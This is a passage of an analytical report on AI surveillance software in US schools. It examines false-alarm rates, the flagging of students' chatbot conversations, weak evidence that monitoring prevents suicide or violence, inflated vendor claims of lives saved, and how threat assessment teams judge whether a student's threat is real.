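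Other alerts were plainly wrong. Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity and deleted the pictures from the students' Google Drives, which led to visits to the principal's office. Students who had kept backups showed that it was a false alarm. Natasha Torkzaban, a student journalist, told AP that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

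The district has released several other counts that are easy to misread. In July 2024, the superintendent said that Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items, that the district had acted on 1,000 of them, and that 28 were possible student situations, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*. The 260,000 must count something other than "detections", perhaps every item that the software picked out before a person looked at it. Gaggle made only 408 detections in its first few weeks, a pace that would have produced roughly 4,000 by July. Dividing 1,000 by 260,000 gives 0.4%, but that is therefore not a reliable measure of how many alerts were worthwhile. The 1,000 items are probably much the same alerts that AP counted, in which case "acted on" may mean little more than that somebody reviewed them.

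The district's counts of emergencies are also inconsistent. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024) reports that, in April 2024, a district spokesperson said Gaggle had analyzed more than 11 million items and alerted administrators to 31 imminent threats. Three months later, the superintendent's count was 28. A running total can't fall, so the two were presumably using different definitions.

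Gaggle reduced the number of items staff had to sort through. For the first few weeks, the district ran its old keyword filter alongside Gaggle, and the filter made 546,572 detections while Gaggle made 408. The spokesperson told the Lawrence Journal-World that a large majority of the filter's detections were false because it couldn't consider context. Gaggle turned 188 of its detections into alerts, nine of them urgent. That was still about seven alerts a day, many outside working hours. Staff who had expected alerts only rarely were overwhelmed, and the superintendent apologized to them.

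District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. This may well have worked, but the district hasn't published separate nonissue rates for the months before and after the change.

### How much does human review remove?

When critics bring up false alarms, vendors usually point to their human reviewers. Gaggle says that its trained team reviews every safety concern and that this reduces false positives. In Teen Vogue's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges*, Lightspeed's chief of staff says the company combines AI with trained safety specialists to minimize false alerts. The amount of training Gaggle's reviewers have is disputed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that Gaggle outsources its reviews to contractors.

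Gaggle's national figures give a rough idea of how much human review filters out. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) states that in the 2024–25 school year the company analyzed nearly 6.9 billion pieces of student content, its reviewers looked at more than 8.7 million of them, and it reported 482,203 incidents to districts. The software therefore selected about 1 item in 800 for review, and the company reported about 1 incident for every 18 items reviewed. If each incident corresponds to one item, reviewers dismissed 94% of the items the software selected.

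Reviewers pass on about 5.5% of the items they see, and officials in Lawrence took a little over a third of alerts seriously. Multiplying the two suggests that about 2% of the items the software selects, before anyone checks them, are things a school would consider a real concern. This estimate is crude, because Lawrence is a single district with data from a different period and because one incident may combine several items, but it is about what one would expect from the base rates.

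Reviewers can dismiss a song lyric or a history essay. But a bleak poem could be an assignment or a confession, and a cautious reviewer who doesn't know the student will pass it on.

A company's threshold for reporting a case also affects how many cases schools hear about. Gaggle's 482,203 incidents equal about one for every 12 students it monitors. Securly's *2026 Student Safety and Wellness Trends Report* (2026) counts 71,000 cases that its human team escalated, or about one for every 194 students covered by its Aware product. Differences between the students surely don't explain all of this 16-fold gap. Securly's figure probably covers a narrower and more serious set of cases, and may leave out students whose districts don't use the human team.

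### Vancouver, Washington

The best figure for Vancouver, Washington, is the number of students flagged, not the number of alerts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle raised alerts about nearly 2,200 students between October 2023 and October 2024, roughly 10% of the district's enrollment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about 1 in 4.

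Nobody has published the share of these alerts that were false. The district accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots, so they could read many of the flagged texts. Gaggle had marked over 1,000 of the district's documents as possible signs of suicide risk and almost 800 as possible violent threats. The reporters describe many alerts as serious and many others as false alarms, such as those for an essay about the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends. A sophomore at the arts school had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

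A district could in theory flag 10% of its students without a single false alarm. In CDC's national surveys, 22% of high school students in 2021 and 14% in 2025 said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. However, Vancouver's alerts also covered violence, bullying and other problems, and there is no reason to think that Gaggle found mostly the right students. The figure for the arts school is harder to explain by distress alone. Its students probably write more fiction and poetry than most, and such software tends to mistake dark fiction for danger.

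A school counselor in the district told the reporters they receive three or four alerts a month, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. This suggests that staff take a good share of the alerts seriously, though it doesn't measure how many were accurate. Officials also see some value in false alarms. Another counselor said an alert is a chance to meet a student they may not have met before. That may well be true, but no alert could be called wrong if starting a conversation were enough to make it a success.

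Some other districts have released only totals. Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. Officials said they don't track how well the software works. The school district in Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students. Over four years, Gaggle sent the district's safety program nearly 500 alerts, 72 of which led to involuntary hospitalizations. That is at most one alert a year for every 800 students, whereas in Vancouver Gaggle flagged one student in ten. The Polk figure may leave out alerts that went only to school staff, but the size of the gap also suggests that settings and routing can affect the number of alerts more than how students are doing.

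### GoGuardian's flags on web browsing

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, carried out the most detailed outside study of flags on browsing. For *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley sent public records requests to 27 school districts for the flags that GoGuardian's software had generated. Eight districts provided data and two more sent partial records. After GoGuardian said it had updated its keyword list, the researchers asked the eight again, and three sent complete data.

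Most of the records concern Flagged Activity, a feature that checks each web page's text and source code against a list of keywords. It flagged a Texas student for reading the state's driver handbook, which mentions cocaine. In one district, it flagged more than 900 page visits for the word "colon", including pages about punctuation and Christopher Columbus. It also flagged a National Archives page showing the US Constitution because the page's hidden code contained the titles of books about Bloody Sunday and Nazi Germany.

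The researchers picked those examples partly because they are ridiculous, so a full set of flags is more informative. In a California district of about 4,400 students, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 page visits in six days, about two per student. More than 1,000 were searches for video games that get around the school's filter, about 2,000 were visits to pages related to such games, and 2,400 were visits to YouTube. Just over 100 were searches about drugs, including some about the dangers of marijuana or the film *Cocaine Bear*. The researchers found very little pornography and no direct references to suicide except in a song title.

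If the aim is to find students in danger, nearly all of those flags are false alarms. A district that wants to stop students from playing games in class might disagree. In the same California district, the word "unblocked" triggered more than a quarter of the flags in the preceding week, and almost all of those visits were attempts to reach games. EFF doesn't give an overall false alarm rate. To calculate one, it would first have had to decide what the flags were meant to catch.

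GoGuardian's Smart Alerts feature uses a machine-learning model to flag a page when the model is at least 50% confident that the content is explicit. If that confidence were a true probability, at least half of the alerts would be correct. In the dozens of alerts that one Texas district released, the researchers found only two that involved explicit material, plus a few that correctly identified searches about self-harm. The others included an online calculator and a short story by Gabriel García Márquez. The model's scores overstated the probability that a page was explicit, at least on the pages these students visited.

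Beacon, GoGuardian's product for detecting suicide and self-harm risk, did considerably better. A Florida district released a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, and most involved searches for obviously suicidal phrases. Beacon also made mistakes. It flagged a student looking for a crossword answer to "Western necktie", and another who searched for how to tie a knot and added "(NOT SUICIDAL) chill out".

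In its summary of the study, EFF says that GoGuardian's false positives heavily outweigh its accurate flags and suggests that Beacon may not be much more accurate than the rest. The keyword flags support the first claim. The Florida alerts point against the second, although two dozen alerts are too few to settle the matter. EFF campaigns against student surveillance. Its researchers also judged each flag from the page address and keywords, knowing nothing about the student, so they could have missed a student in trouble whose browsing looked ordinary.

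GoGuardian acknowledges in its guide for schools that Flagged Activity creates "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise". The company told the researchers that it reviews its features regularly, and that its latest review had removed LGBTQ terms and foreign-language words from the list. EFF saw little improvement in the new data. Both rounds of records date from 2023 or earlier and cover the pages students visited, so they can't be applied to a modern classifier that monitors what students write to a chatbot.

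### Securly's data on AI chats

The only large data set on students' AI chats comes from Securly. Between December 1, 2025 and April 17, 2026, the company recorded 2,252,476 chats by 193,603 students in 1,454 districts, and it flagged 47,429 prompts as possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. The table shows the number of flags per chat on each platform, and the last column shows the same rate for Securly's first release, which ended on February 20.

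| Platform | Chats | Flagged prompts | Flags per 100 chats | Flags per 100 chats, first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 838,344 | 35,934 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini | 872,054 | 10,227 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Securly AI Chat | 436,975 | 848 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Other education tools | 105,103 | 420 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All platforms | 2,252,476 | 47,429 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Securly hasn't published how many of these flags its reviewers or the schools dismissed, so the false alarm rate for AI chats is unknown.

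ChatGPT produced more than three times as many flags per chat as Gemini and about 22 times as many as Securly's own chatbot, Securly AI Chat. This may be because students use the platforms differently. A student who wants to talk about something painful may well prefer ChatGPT to a chatbot named after the school's monitoring company. Securly AI Chat also steers students away from topics that their district has ruled out, which may end some conversations before they become worrying.

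The software may also detect danger less consistently on some platforms than on others. Securly built its own chatbot and can see exactly what students type there, but it has to capture ChatGPT conversations from outside. This could cause false alarms or missed dangers, and Securly hasn't released a test that would reveal them, such as running the same prompts through each platform.

Securly also counted chats and flagged prompts in different sets of districts. It counted chats in every district that had turned on its AI monitoring, but flagged prompts only in those that also use Securly Aware, its wellness product. If ChatGPT were more popular in Aware districts than elsewhere, its flag rate would look too high compared with the others. That could explain part of the gap with Gemini, but probably not a 22-fold difference. Based on the table, I think students really do use ChatGPT for more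 sensitive conversations, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The figures for other education tools, the smallest category, are too unreliable to use. Between the two releases, chats on these tools rose by only 1,906, while flags on them rose by 357. That would mean nearly one in five of the new chats contained a warning sign, which is hard to believe. Securly more likely changed which tools it counts in that category.

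### Are AI chats really flagged five times as often as searches?

Securly flagged about 2% of AI interactions in its first release but 0.4% of web searches, according to Klein. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein that it was too early to pinpoint the reason, but noted that the company had spent many years refining its detection for searches and had only just begun working on AI chats. If inexperience explains the gap, many of the extra flags are false alarms, and the rate should fall as Securly improves its classifier. In April, the rate was still about 2 flags per 100 chats.

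Much of the gap may come from how Securly calculated the 2%. The company describes it as a share of prompts, but the 47,429 flagged prompts are equal to 2.1% of the number of chats. Securly blocked or redirected students 2,784,132 times in 486,744 chats, or nearly six times per affected chat. If each block or redirection involved a separate prompt, and each remaining chat contained at least one prompt, then students sent at least 4.5 million prompts and Securly flagged at most about 1% of them.

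A web search, by contrast, is a single query. If the average chat contained five prompts, the rate per prompt would be about 0.4%, the same as for searches. The actual average isn't public, and the rate is higher within Aware districts if many districts don't use Aware. But Securly's published comparison isn't evidence that students are more likely to reveal distress to a chatbot than to a search engine, or that the newer classifier makes more mistakes.

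One of Klein's examples also shows why counting searches and chats separately can be misleading. A student made several searches about nerves in the arm, which could have passed for anatomy homework, and then asked a chatbot about suicide. Securly identified the student to district officials. The searches became alarming only when read with the chat, so a classifier that scored each search on its own could reasonably have failed to flag them.

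### Misses and doubtful nonissues

Alerts alone can't reveal misses, and none of the districts described here has published a count of them, so the evidence is limited to a few hints. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Gaggle failed to detect test messages about self-harm written by student journalists at Lawrence High School. Smith doesn't say how many messages they tried, so we know that misses happen but not how often. In Vancouver, a counselor said that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. Misses may therefore become more common the longer a school uses the software.

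Even a correct flag, which would look like a success in a count of alerts, can stop a student's message from reaching a teacher. The Lawrence students found that when a student in crisis emailed a teacher and used the word "suicide", Gaggle intercepted the message and sent it to a reviewer, who forwarded it to administrators. The Lawrence Times reports that the teacher never received the email and that nobody told the student.

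The label "nonissue" is also uncertain, because it records a staff member's conclusion, perhaps reached after a short talk with a student who had good reason to say that nothing was wrong. Some of the nonissues in Lawrence may have been real cases, and some of the alerts that officials took seriously may have been harmless. To check, the district could have had two trained people independently judge a sample of alerts, then followed up with the students months later. In September 2024, the district told Budington that it had no audits of Gaggle's efficacy or bias. Gaggle declined to answer his questions fully, citing intellectual property.

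More recent figures from Lawrence would help, but they are hard to get. In the summer of 2025, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. A local newspaper then asked for documents about the change. After about three months, the district released an invoice and asked for nearly $13,000 to produce the other documents, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026). When the newspaper narrowed its request, the district lowered the price to nearly $1,500.

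## Does monitoring prevent suicide or violence?

A high rate of false alarms might be acceptable if monitoring saved lives. The companies say it does, and many school counselors agree, but no independent study has yet shown whether monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Nearly all the evidence is about the older kind of monitoring, not the monitoring of AI chats.

### The best case for monitoring

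Monitoring could help most with the many students whose distress no adult knows about. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. *Contemporary Pediatrics* describes an analysis of youth suicides in which doctors relying on clinical history alone might have missed nearly half of those who died, though some of these young people may just have had little in their records.

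Tracy Clements, the counseling director in Neosho, Missouri, was skeptical when offered an early version of such software. Within weeks, it alerted her that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the student's home and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements told The Pitch (*Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*) that the software also caught sociable, successful students who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google".

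Some students use the monitoring on purpose. A former superintendent told Bryan and Lurye that a middle school student in the Highline district near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them.

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed school staff and health care providers for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, first published in 2023. K-12 Dive reports that they also learned of cases in which the software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programs would have missed. But they found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks overall. In a 2024 article for Time, RAND researchers wrote that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or measured how many at-risk students the software missed.

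### The Beacon county study

The strongest claim for monitoring since then comes from a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's alert product, to 1,236 control counties. Both groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021–2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference was still significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

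The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

estimated effect = (Beacon counties after − before) − (control counties after − before)

Suppose both groups started at 10 suicides per 100,000 young people, and the rate then rose to 11 in the control counties and fell to 8.1 in the Beacon counties. The estimated effect would be (8.1 − 10) − (11 − 10) = −2.9, or 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national rise in suicides.

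The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Beacon. Similar rates before the pandemic make that more plausible but don't establish it. The data start in 2018, and two pre-pandemic years are too few to compare trends in such rare events.

Districts also choose whether to buy Beacon, and those that do may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Clements had started building a community mental health task force before the software arrived in Neosho. In a county like that, the method would count whatever the task force achieved as an effect of Beacon. Counting only sustained use could add to the bias, because a district that lost its counselors, or lost faith in the software after a student's death, might stop using it and drop out of the Beacon group.

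The pandemic makes the comparison even harder. The Post Millennial quotes a National Bureau of Economic Research study that linked the return to in-person school to an increase in teen suicides of as much as 18%. If Beacon districts stayed online longer than others, their suicide rates could have been lower in early 2021 whatever software they used. Nearly all schools had reopened by that fall, so closures are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

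Chance strongly affects the figures for any one county. *The School Suicide Policy Evaluation Tool (SSPET)* gives the national suicide rate for ages 10 to 24 as 10.3 per 100,000. At that rate, a county with 20,000 people of that age would average about four suicides in two years, but by luck alone it would have roughly a one in five chance of two or fewer and a similar chance of six or more. Averaging over 65 counties removes much of this noise, and the difference was statistically significant, so chance is probably not the main explanation. The study leaves out more than half of the roughly 3,100 US counties, and the result could depend on which counties it omits.

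The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A county's suicide rate includes young people who attend private schools, live in districts without Beacon or have left school. To lower the county's rate by 26.4%, Beacon might have to cover 80% of its young people, detect half of those who would otherwise have died, and lead adults to save two-thirds of those it detected, and each of these figures seems high.

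For comparison, *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports that suicides among people aged 15 to 23 were 11% below projections after the national 988 crisis hotline opened. The Miami Herald adds that the decline was steepest in states that answered more calls, as one would expect if the hotline helped. A similar analysis of Beacon could test whether suicides fell most where the largest share of students used monitored devices.

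GoGuardian seems to have been involved in the research. A footnote in its announcement of the "new study" begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data" (GoGuardian, 2025). The announcement names neither the researchers nor a funder, and it ends by inviting readers to request a demo. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis using the list of Beacon counties, although a company can do sound research on its own product. The study states that "causal inferences are limited". Beacon may well have prevented some deaths, but a district shouldn't expect it to cut suicides by a quarter.

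### Why the Bark study can't validate the alerts

Sumner and colleagues, from the CDC and the monitoring company Bark, examined whether students' earlier online activity predicts a severe alert about suicide or self-harm. They matched each of 227 students who had such an alert in the 2019–20 school year with five students who did not (1,135 controls in total). Each control attended the same school as the student they were matched with, had been monitored since the same day and was about equally active online.

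The researchers then counted how many of eight kinds of content Bark had previously flagged for each student: cyberbullying, violence, drugs, sexual content, hate speech, profanity, depression and less severe self-harm content.

| Categories flagged earlier | Adjusted odds ratio for a severe alert | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (comparison group) | |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.0–8.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.5–12.5 |
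| 3 | 15.2 | 6.8–34.2 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 14.8–80.0 |
| 5 or more | 78.6 | 34.4–179.8 |

An odds ratio of 78.6 means that the odds of a severe alert were 78.6 times as high for students with earlier flags in five or more categories as for students with none, but such an alert could still be unlikely. For example, if 1 in 10,000 students with no earlier flags went on to have a severe alert, about 1 in 130 students with flags in five or more categories would. The real rates can't be calculated from the study because the researchers chose how many controls to include.

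The larger problem is that the outcome is itself a Bark alert. Bark's model detected the severe statements and Bark's reviewers confirmed them, but nobody checked hospital records or interviewed the students. Suppose a student writes a grim novel on a school account. The dialogue triggers flags for profanity, violence, drugs, sexual content and depression. Then a character writes a farewell letter, and a reviewer mistakes it for the student's own. The student enters the study as a case with earlier flags in five categories, and this false alarm strengthens the correlation. A student who attempted suicide without typing anything about it could have ended up among the controls.

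The odds ratios could therefore rise just as steeply if many of the severe alerts were wrong. They do suggest that a student's earlier flags help predict later ones, which might help staff decide which alerts to read first. To validate the alerts, researchers would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the software. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025) shows that this is possible, at least in hospitals, by evaluating how well screening and risk algorithms identify emergency patients at risk of a suicide attempt.

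### Do alerts tell parents anything new?

Burke and colleagues surveyed parents who had received a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that monitors texts, social media and browsing on a child's phone. Of the 217 parents in the final sample, about 32% (69) said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. About 72% said it had made them closer to their child.

This is the best evidence that alerts can give adults new information, but the 32% is a share of worried parents, not of all alerts. The researchers were studying how parents respond to perceived risk, so they screened out parents who weren't concerned about the alert. Of the 290 who passed the screening and completed most of the survey, 73 then said they had no concern at all, and the researchers excluded them too. The survey therefore can't measure how often an alert is useful.

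The survey also did not establish whether the children were in danger, and the children were not asked whether they felt closer to their parents. Parents may respond quite differently to an alert from an app they chose than to a call from the principal.

None of this changes RAND's conclusion much. There is now one study of deaths, which has serious weaknesses, and one survey suggesting that some alerts provide information that wasn't already known. The American Academy of Pediatrics wrote in January 2025 that there was too little data to judge how well the tools identify students at risk. That July, O'Daffer and colleagues still described a "dearth of research" on whether the products prevent harm.

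### How companies count the lives they save

Gaggle says that it helped save 1,088 students' lives in the 2024–25 school year and 6,344 over five years. According to *Suicide & Self-Harm* (Railton, 2021), a post on its website, the company counts a life as saved if a district reported that it was or if the student wrote "a clear and definitive plan".

Gaggle used this method to count 1,408 lives saved in 2020–21 among 5.2 million students. At the national rate for ages 10 to 24, about 540 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year. Even if monitoring had prevented every suicide, Gaggle's count could be right only if its students would otherwise have died by suicide at 2.6 times the national rate. The discrepancy is larger still because the national rate includes people in their early twenties, who die by suicide more often than schoolchildren.

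The count is so high because most students who plan suicide don't die by it. In the CDC's 2025 survey, 12% of high school students had made a plan in the past year, more than a thousand times the share who die by suicide. A plan that alarms a reviewer is probably more serious than the average plan in a survey. But even if all 1,408 students would otherwise have made an attempt that needed medical treatment, preventing those attempts would have averted something like 14 deaths. About 1% of high school students make such an attempt each year, roughly 100 for every death. Preventing them would still be a great achievement, but Gaggle's figures can't show that it happened.

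GoGuardian's count is even less informative. In September 2025, the company said that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to the footnote, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon had notified schools about. The estimate therefore assumes that every alert was correct, every student would otherwise have come to harm, and every school prevented it. GoGuardian repeats the number in its product guide, along with a survey in which 87% of Beacon users said their students and communities were safer.

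The company also cites Neosho, where student suicides fell from about two a year to none in four years. If the true rate had stayed at two a year, four years without a death would have been extremely unlikely, so something probably changed. But districts often act after an unusually bad period, and rates tend to fall after such periods even if nobody acts. GoGuardian says that Neosho's rate had been 30 times the national average. Two deaths a year would be 30 times the average only in a district with about 650 students. Neosho has several thousand, so the claim may describe a single very bad year.

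Suicide risk was also falling elsewhere. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that the national suicide rate for ages 10 to 24 was lower in 2024 than at its 2021 peak. In Missouri, the share of surveyed students who had seriously considered suicide fell from 22% in 2021 to 11.7% in 2024. According to The Pitch, Clements doesn't give Beacon full credit and also points to the district's earlier work teaching students coping skills and where to find help.

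### Violence

The evidence on violence is weaker. Gaggle reported more than 3,300 "violent threats resolved" for 2020–21, according to METAA (2022), but that count doesn't measure how many of the students would have hurt anyone. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring reduces violence. O'Daffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that cameras, guards and metal detectors don't prevent violence. This is only weak evidence against software that reads messages, because it works so differently.

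Even a good study couldn't show that monitoring prevents school shootings. Current or former students carry out about one active shooter attack a year nationwide. If half of all schools used monitoring and it prevented half of the attacks there, researchers would need roughly 90 years of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Fights, weapons at school, injuries and bullying are common enough to study.

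Bullying is another case where detection may not be enough. The Owasso district in Oklahoma has used Gaggle since 2016 and gets alerts about harassment. In the 2023–24 school year, a nonbinary student named Nex Benedict died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. More alerts would have added little in those cases because the district already knew about them.

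### What does monitoring add?

A district could spend its monitoring money on counselors instead. Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, or about $5 per student per year. Bryan and Lurye put the total at roughly the cost of one extra counselor. Monitoring can reach far more students, since one counselor can't get to know all 22,000. But the software creates more work for the counselors a district already has, whereas an extra counselor can help students. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors.

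Students are more likely to tell friends than adults about suicidal thoughts, so a trusted way for friends to report concerns could reach many of the students monitoring is meant to find. A friend may also know whether a bleak message was a joke. Monitoring could still help students who tell nobody but type their thoughts into a search box or chatbot.

In mental health screening, students knowingly answer direct questions. *A Third of Public Schools Require Mental Health Screenings* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 30.5% of principals in a national survey said their school required it. Some students will hide their thoughts on a questionnaire, as they might from monitoring they know about. Asking students about suicide doesn't seem to make them consider it. *Feasibility of School-Based Identification of Children and Adolescents* found two studies that tested this, and neither found more distress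 or suicidal thinking among students who had been asked.

The benefits and harms of screening for suicide risk are also unknown, according to *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews. The overview concludes that school-based prevention programs probably reduce suicidal thoughts and attempts in the short term. One of these programs, Signs of Suicide, reduced suicidal behavior in a randomized study, as *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* reports. On current evidence, a district should fund a program like this before it pays for monitoring.

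### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole schools or districts, because students in the same school share counselors and friends. One group would keep its existing services, a second would add monitoring, and a third would spend the same amount on counselors or a prevention program. Without the third group, a trial could show whether adding monitoring is better than existing services alone, but not whether it is the best use of the money.

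The main outcome should come from hospital and death records, which don't depend on what the software flags. Clinicians could also interview a sample of flagged and unflagged students without knowing who had been flagged. That would finally produce estimates of false alarms and misses. Anyone the clinicians found to be in danger would get help, whichever group their school was in.

Suicide deaths are too rare to be the main outcome of a trial. A trial would need to follow about 14 million students per group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. Suicide attempts that need medical treatment are roughly 100 times as common, so about 150,000 students per group would be enough to detect the same percentage reduction. Randomizing by school would raise both numbers, perhaps considerably, but a few large states or one large vendor could still feasibly run a trial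 that measured attempts.

Schools without any monitoring would be hard to find, since nearly nine in ten teachers say their school does some. Monitoring of AI chats is newer, so a trial could add chat alerts in randomly chosen districts and leave the older monitoring in place everywhere. Vendors could start such a trial themselves. GoGuardian already lets districts try Beacon free for 90 days, and when more districts want a new feature than the company can set up at once, it could choose at random which get it first.

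## How do schools tell a real threat from a joke?

When an alert quotes a student saying they will kill someone, the school has to find out whether the student means it. Schools faced that problem long before they had monitoring software. The most studied human method is threat assessment, a structured inquiry by a school team into whether a student who made a threat actually poses one.

*Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (Cornell, 2025) says about 85% of American schools report having a threat assessment team. The share was 64% in 2019–20. However, schools mean different things by the term, according to EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024). The University of Virginia's *School Threat Assessment Practices* describes a comparison of 12 published guides, which covered from 8 to 86 components of the process.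 Nearly all the research on outcomes concerns one model, the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Dewey Cornell, a forensic clinical psychologist at the university, led its development from 2001.

### Making a threat and posing one

After the school shootings of the 1990s, including the one at Columbine High School in 1999, the FBI and the Secret Service each studied the attackers. The Secret Service already used threat assessment to protect public officials. Papers in the Virginia Youth Violence Project's *Threat Assessment Research Publications* explain that both agencies advised schools against profiles and checklists of warning signs. Many attackers were depressed, had been bullied or were preoccupied with violent films and games, but the same is true of a great many students who never attack anyone. A checklist of these traits would therefore flag many harmless students,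 which is the same base-rate problem that a classifier has.

More usefully, the Secret Service found that more than three-quarters of attackers had revealed their interest in attacking the school, usually to a friend or classmate. The share was lower in Densley and Peterson's later data. Both agencies recommended that schools train teams to investigate threats.

Most threats are harmless too. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* cites a survey of 9,487 students in grades 3 to 12. More than half of the secondary school boys and about 40% of the girls said they had threatened someone with physical violence in the past year. But Cornell calculates that the average school can expect a fatal shooting once every 5,909 years, since 22 of 130,000 schools had one in 2024.

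A student makes a threat by expressing an intent to harm someone, but poses a threat only if the intent is real. A student who threatens someone as a joke or in an outburst has made a threat but doesn't pose one. A student who secretly plans an attack poses a threat without having made one, and a threat assessment team can't help until somebody notices the planning.

### The five steps

A team usually includes a principal or assistant principal, a counselor or psychologist, and a police officer assigned to the school. The current guidelines, as Cornell presents them, have five steps:

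1. Interview the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, write down the exact words, and decide whether there was any sign of an intent to harm.
2. Try to resolve the threat as transient, meaning that the student has no lasting intent to harm anyone. An explanation or apology is often enough.
3. If that fails, treat the threat as substantive, meaning that the intent may outlast the incident. Staff protect and warn the intended victim, contact parents and try to settle the conflict. A threat to hit or fight is "serious", and the process ends here.
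4. If the threat is "very serious", meaning a threat to kill, rape or severely injure, add a mental health screening and a police investigation, and write a safety plan.
5. Carry out the safety plan, stay in contact with the student and revise the plan as needed.

The same words can end up in any category. In Cornell's training example, two students report that a boy named Ben said he was going to kill another student, Caleb.

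| What the team learns | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ben was talking about a video game, and Caleb confirms it | Not a threat |
| Ben was angry about trash talk over basketball and is sorry, and witnesses support his account | Transient |
| Ben says he won't kill anyone but expects a fight if the trash talk continues | Serious substantive |
| Ben denies saying it, but the school's police officer reports that the boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumored to have a gun | Very serious substantive |

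Under the guidelines, a team that can't decide whether a threat is transient or substantive should treat it as substantive. The guidelines also separate danger from misbehavior. A hoax bomb threat may be a crime, but it is transient if the student has no bomb and no intention of hurting anyone. Under zero-tolerance rules, by contrast, schools can punish a student before anyone has asked what the student meant.

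Staff learn in the training that a student doesn't need a threat assessment just for writing an essay that describes a violent event. Gaggle can still alert schools to violent stories that, under the guidelines, wouldn't call for an assessment on their own.

### A chatbot prompt, step by step

Suppose a ninth-grader types into ChatGPT on a school laptop, "I'm going to kill Jordan on Friday. How do I stop him seeing me coming?" The monitoring software flags the prompt and sends it to the assistant principal with the student's name.

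The assistant principal starts by asking the student what happened, what they meant, why they wrote it and what they are going to do now. If the student and Jordan have an online match on Friday and Jordan confirms it, there is no threat. If the student was furious about a video Jordan posted but has calmed down and apologizes, the team can resolve the threat as transient. If the student still wants to fight, staff keep the two apart, warn Jordan and call both families. If the student has been trying to get a relative's handgun, the team moves on to a police investigation and a safety plan.

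The prompt is identical in all four cases. On its own, it can't show:

- whether the student typed it or a friend borrowed the laptop
- whether "kill" refers to a game, a story or a real person
- whether the student is still angry
- what happened between the two, and whether they have made up
- whether the student has been violent before, has made any preparations or can get a weapon

The team should see the whole conversation, because the rest of it may answer some of these questions. Earlier messages about game maps would be reassuring, but ones about opening a gun safe would not. A reviewer at the monitoring company can't interview anybody, so even the first step has to happen at the school.

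Prompts may also differ from the threats that teams usually handle. A student who threatens a classmate in a crowded hallway may be trying to frighten or impress people. A student alone with a chatbot has no audience and so is less likely to be showing off, and a request for practical help could be a sign of planning. But students also use chatbots for fiction and role-play, which can produce plenty of violent text with no intent behind it. We can't tell from the outcome studies which of these matters more.

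### How often do students act on their threats?

The best-known figures come from Virginia, which required every public school to have a threat assessment team from the 2014–15 school year. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) analyzed 1,865 threats to harm others from that first year, with each school describing up to five cases. The schools judged about two-thirds of the threats to be low-risk or transient, and in 97% of cases they knew of no attempt to carry out the threat.

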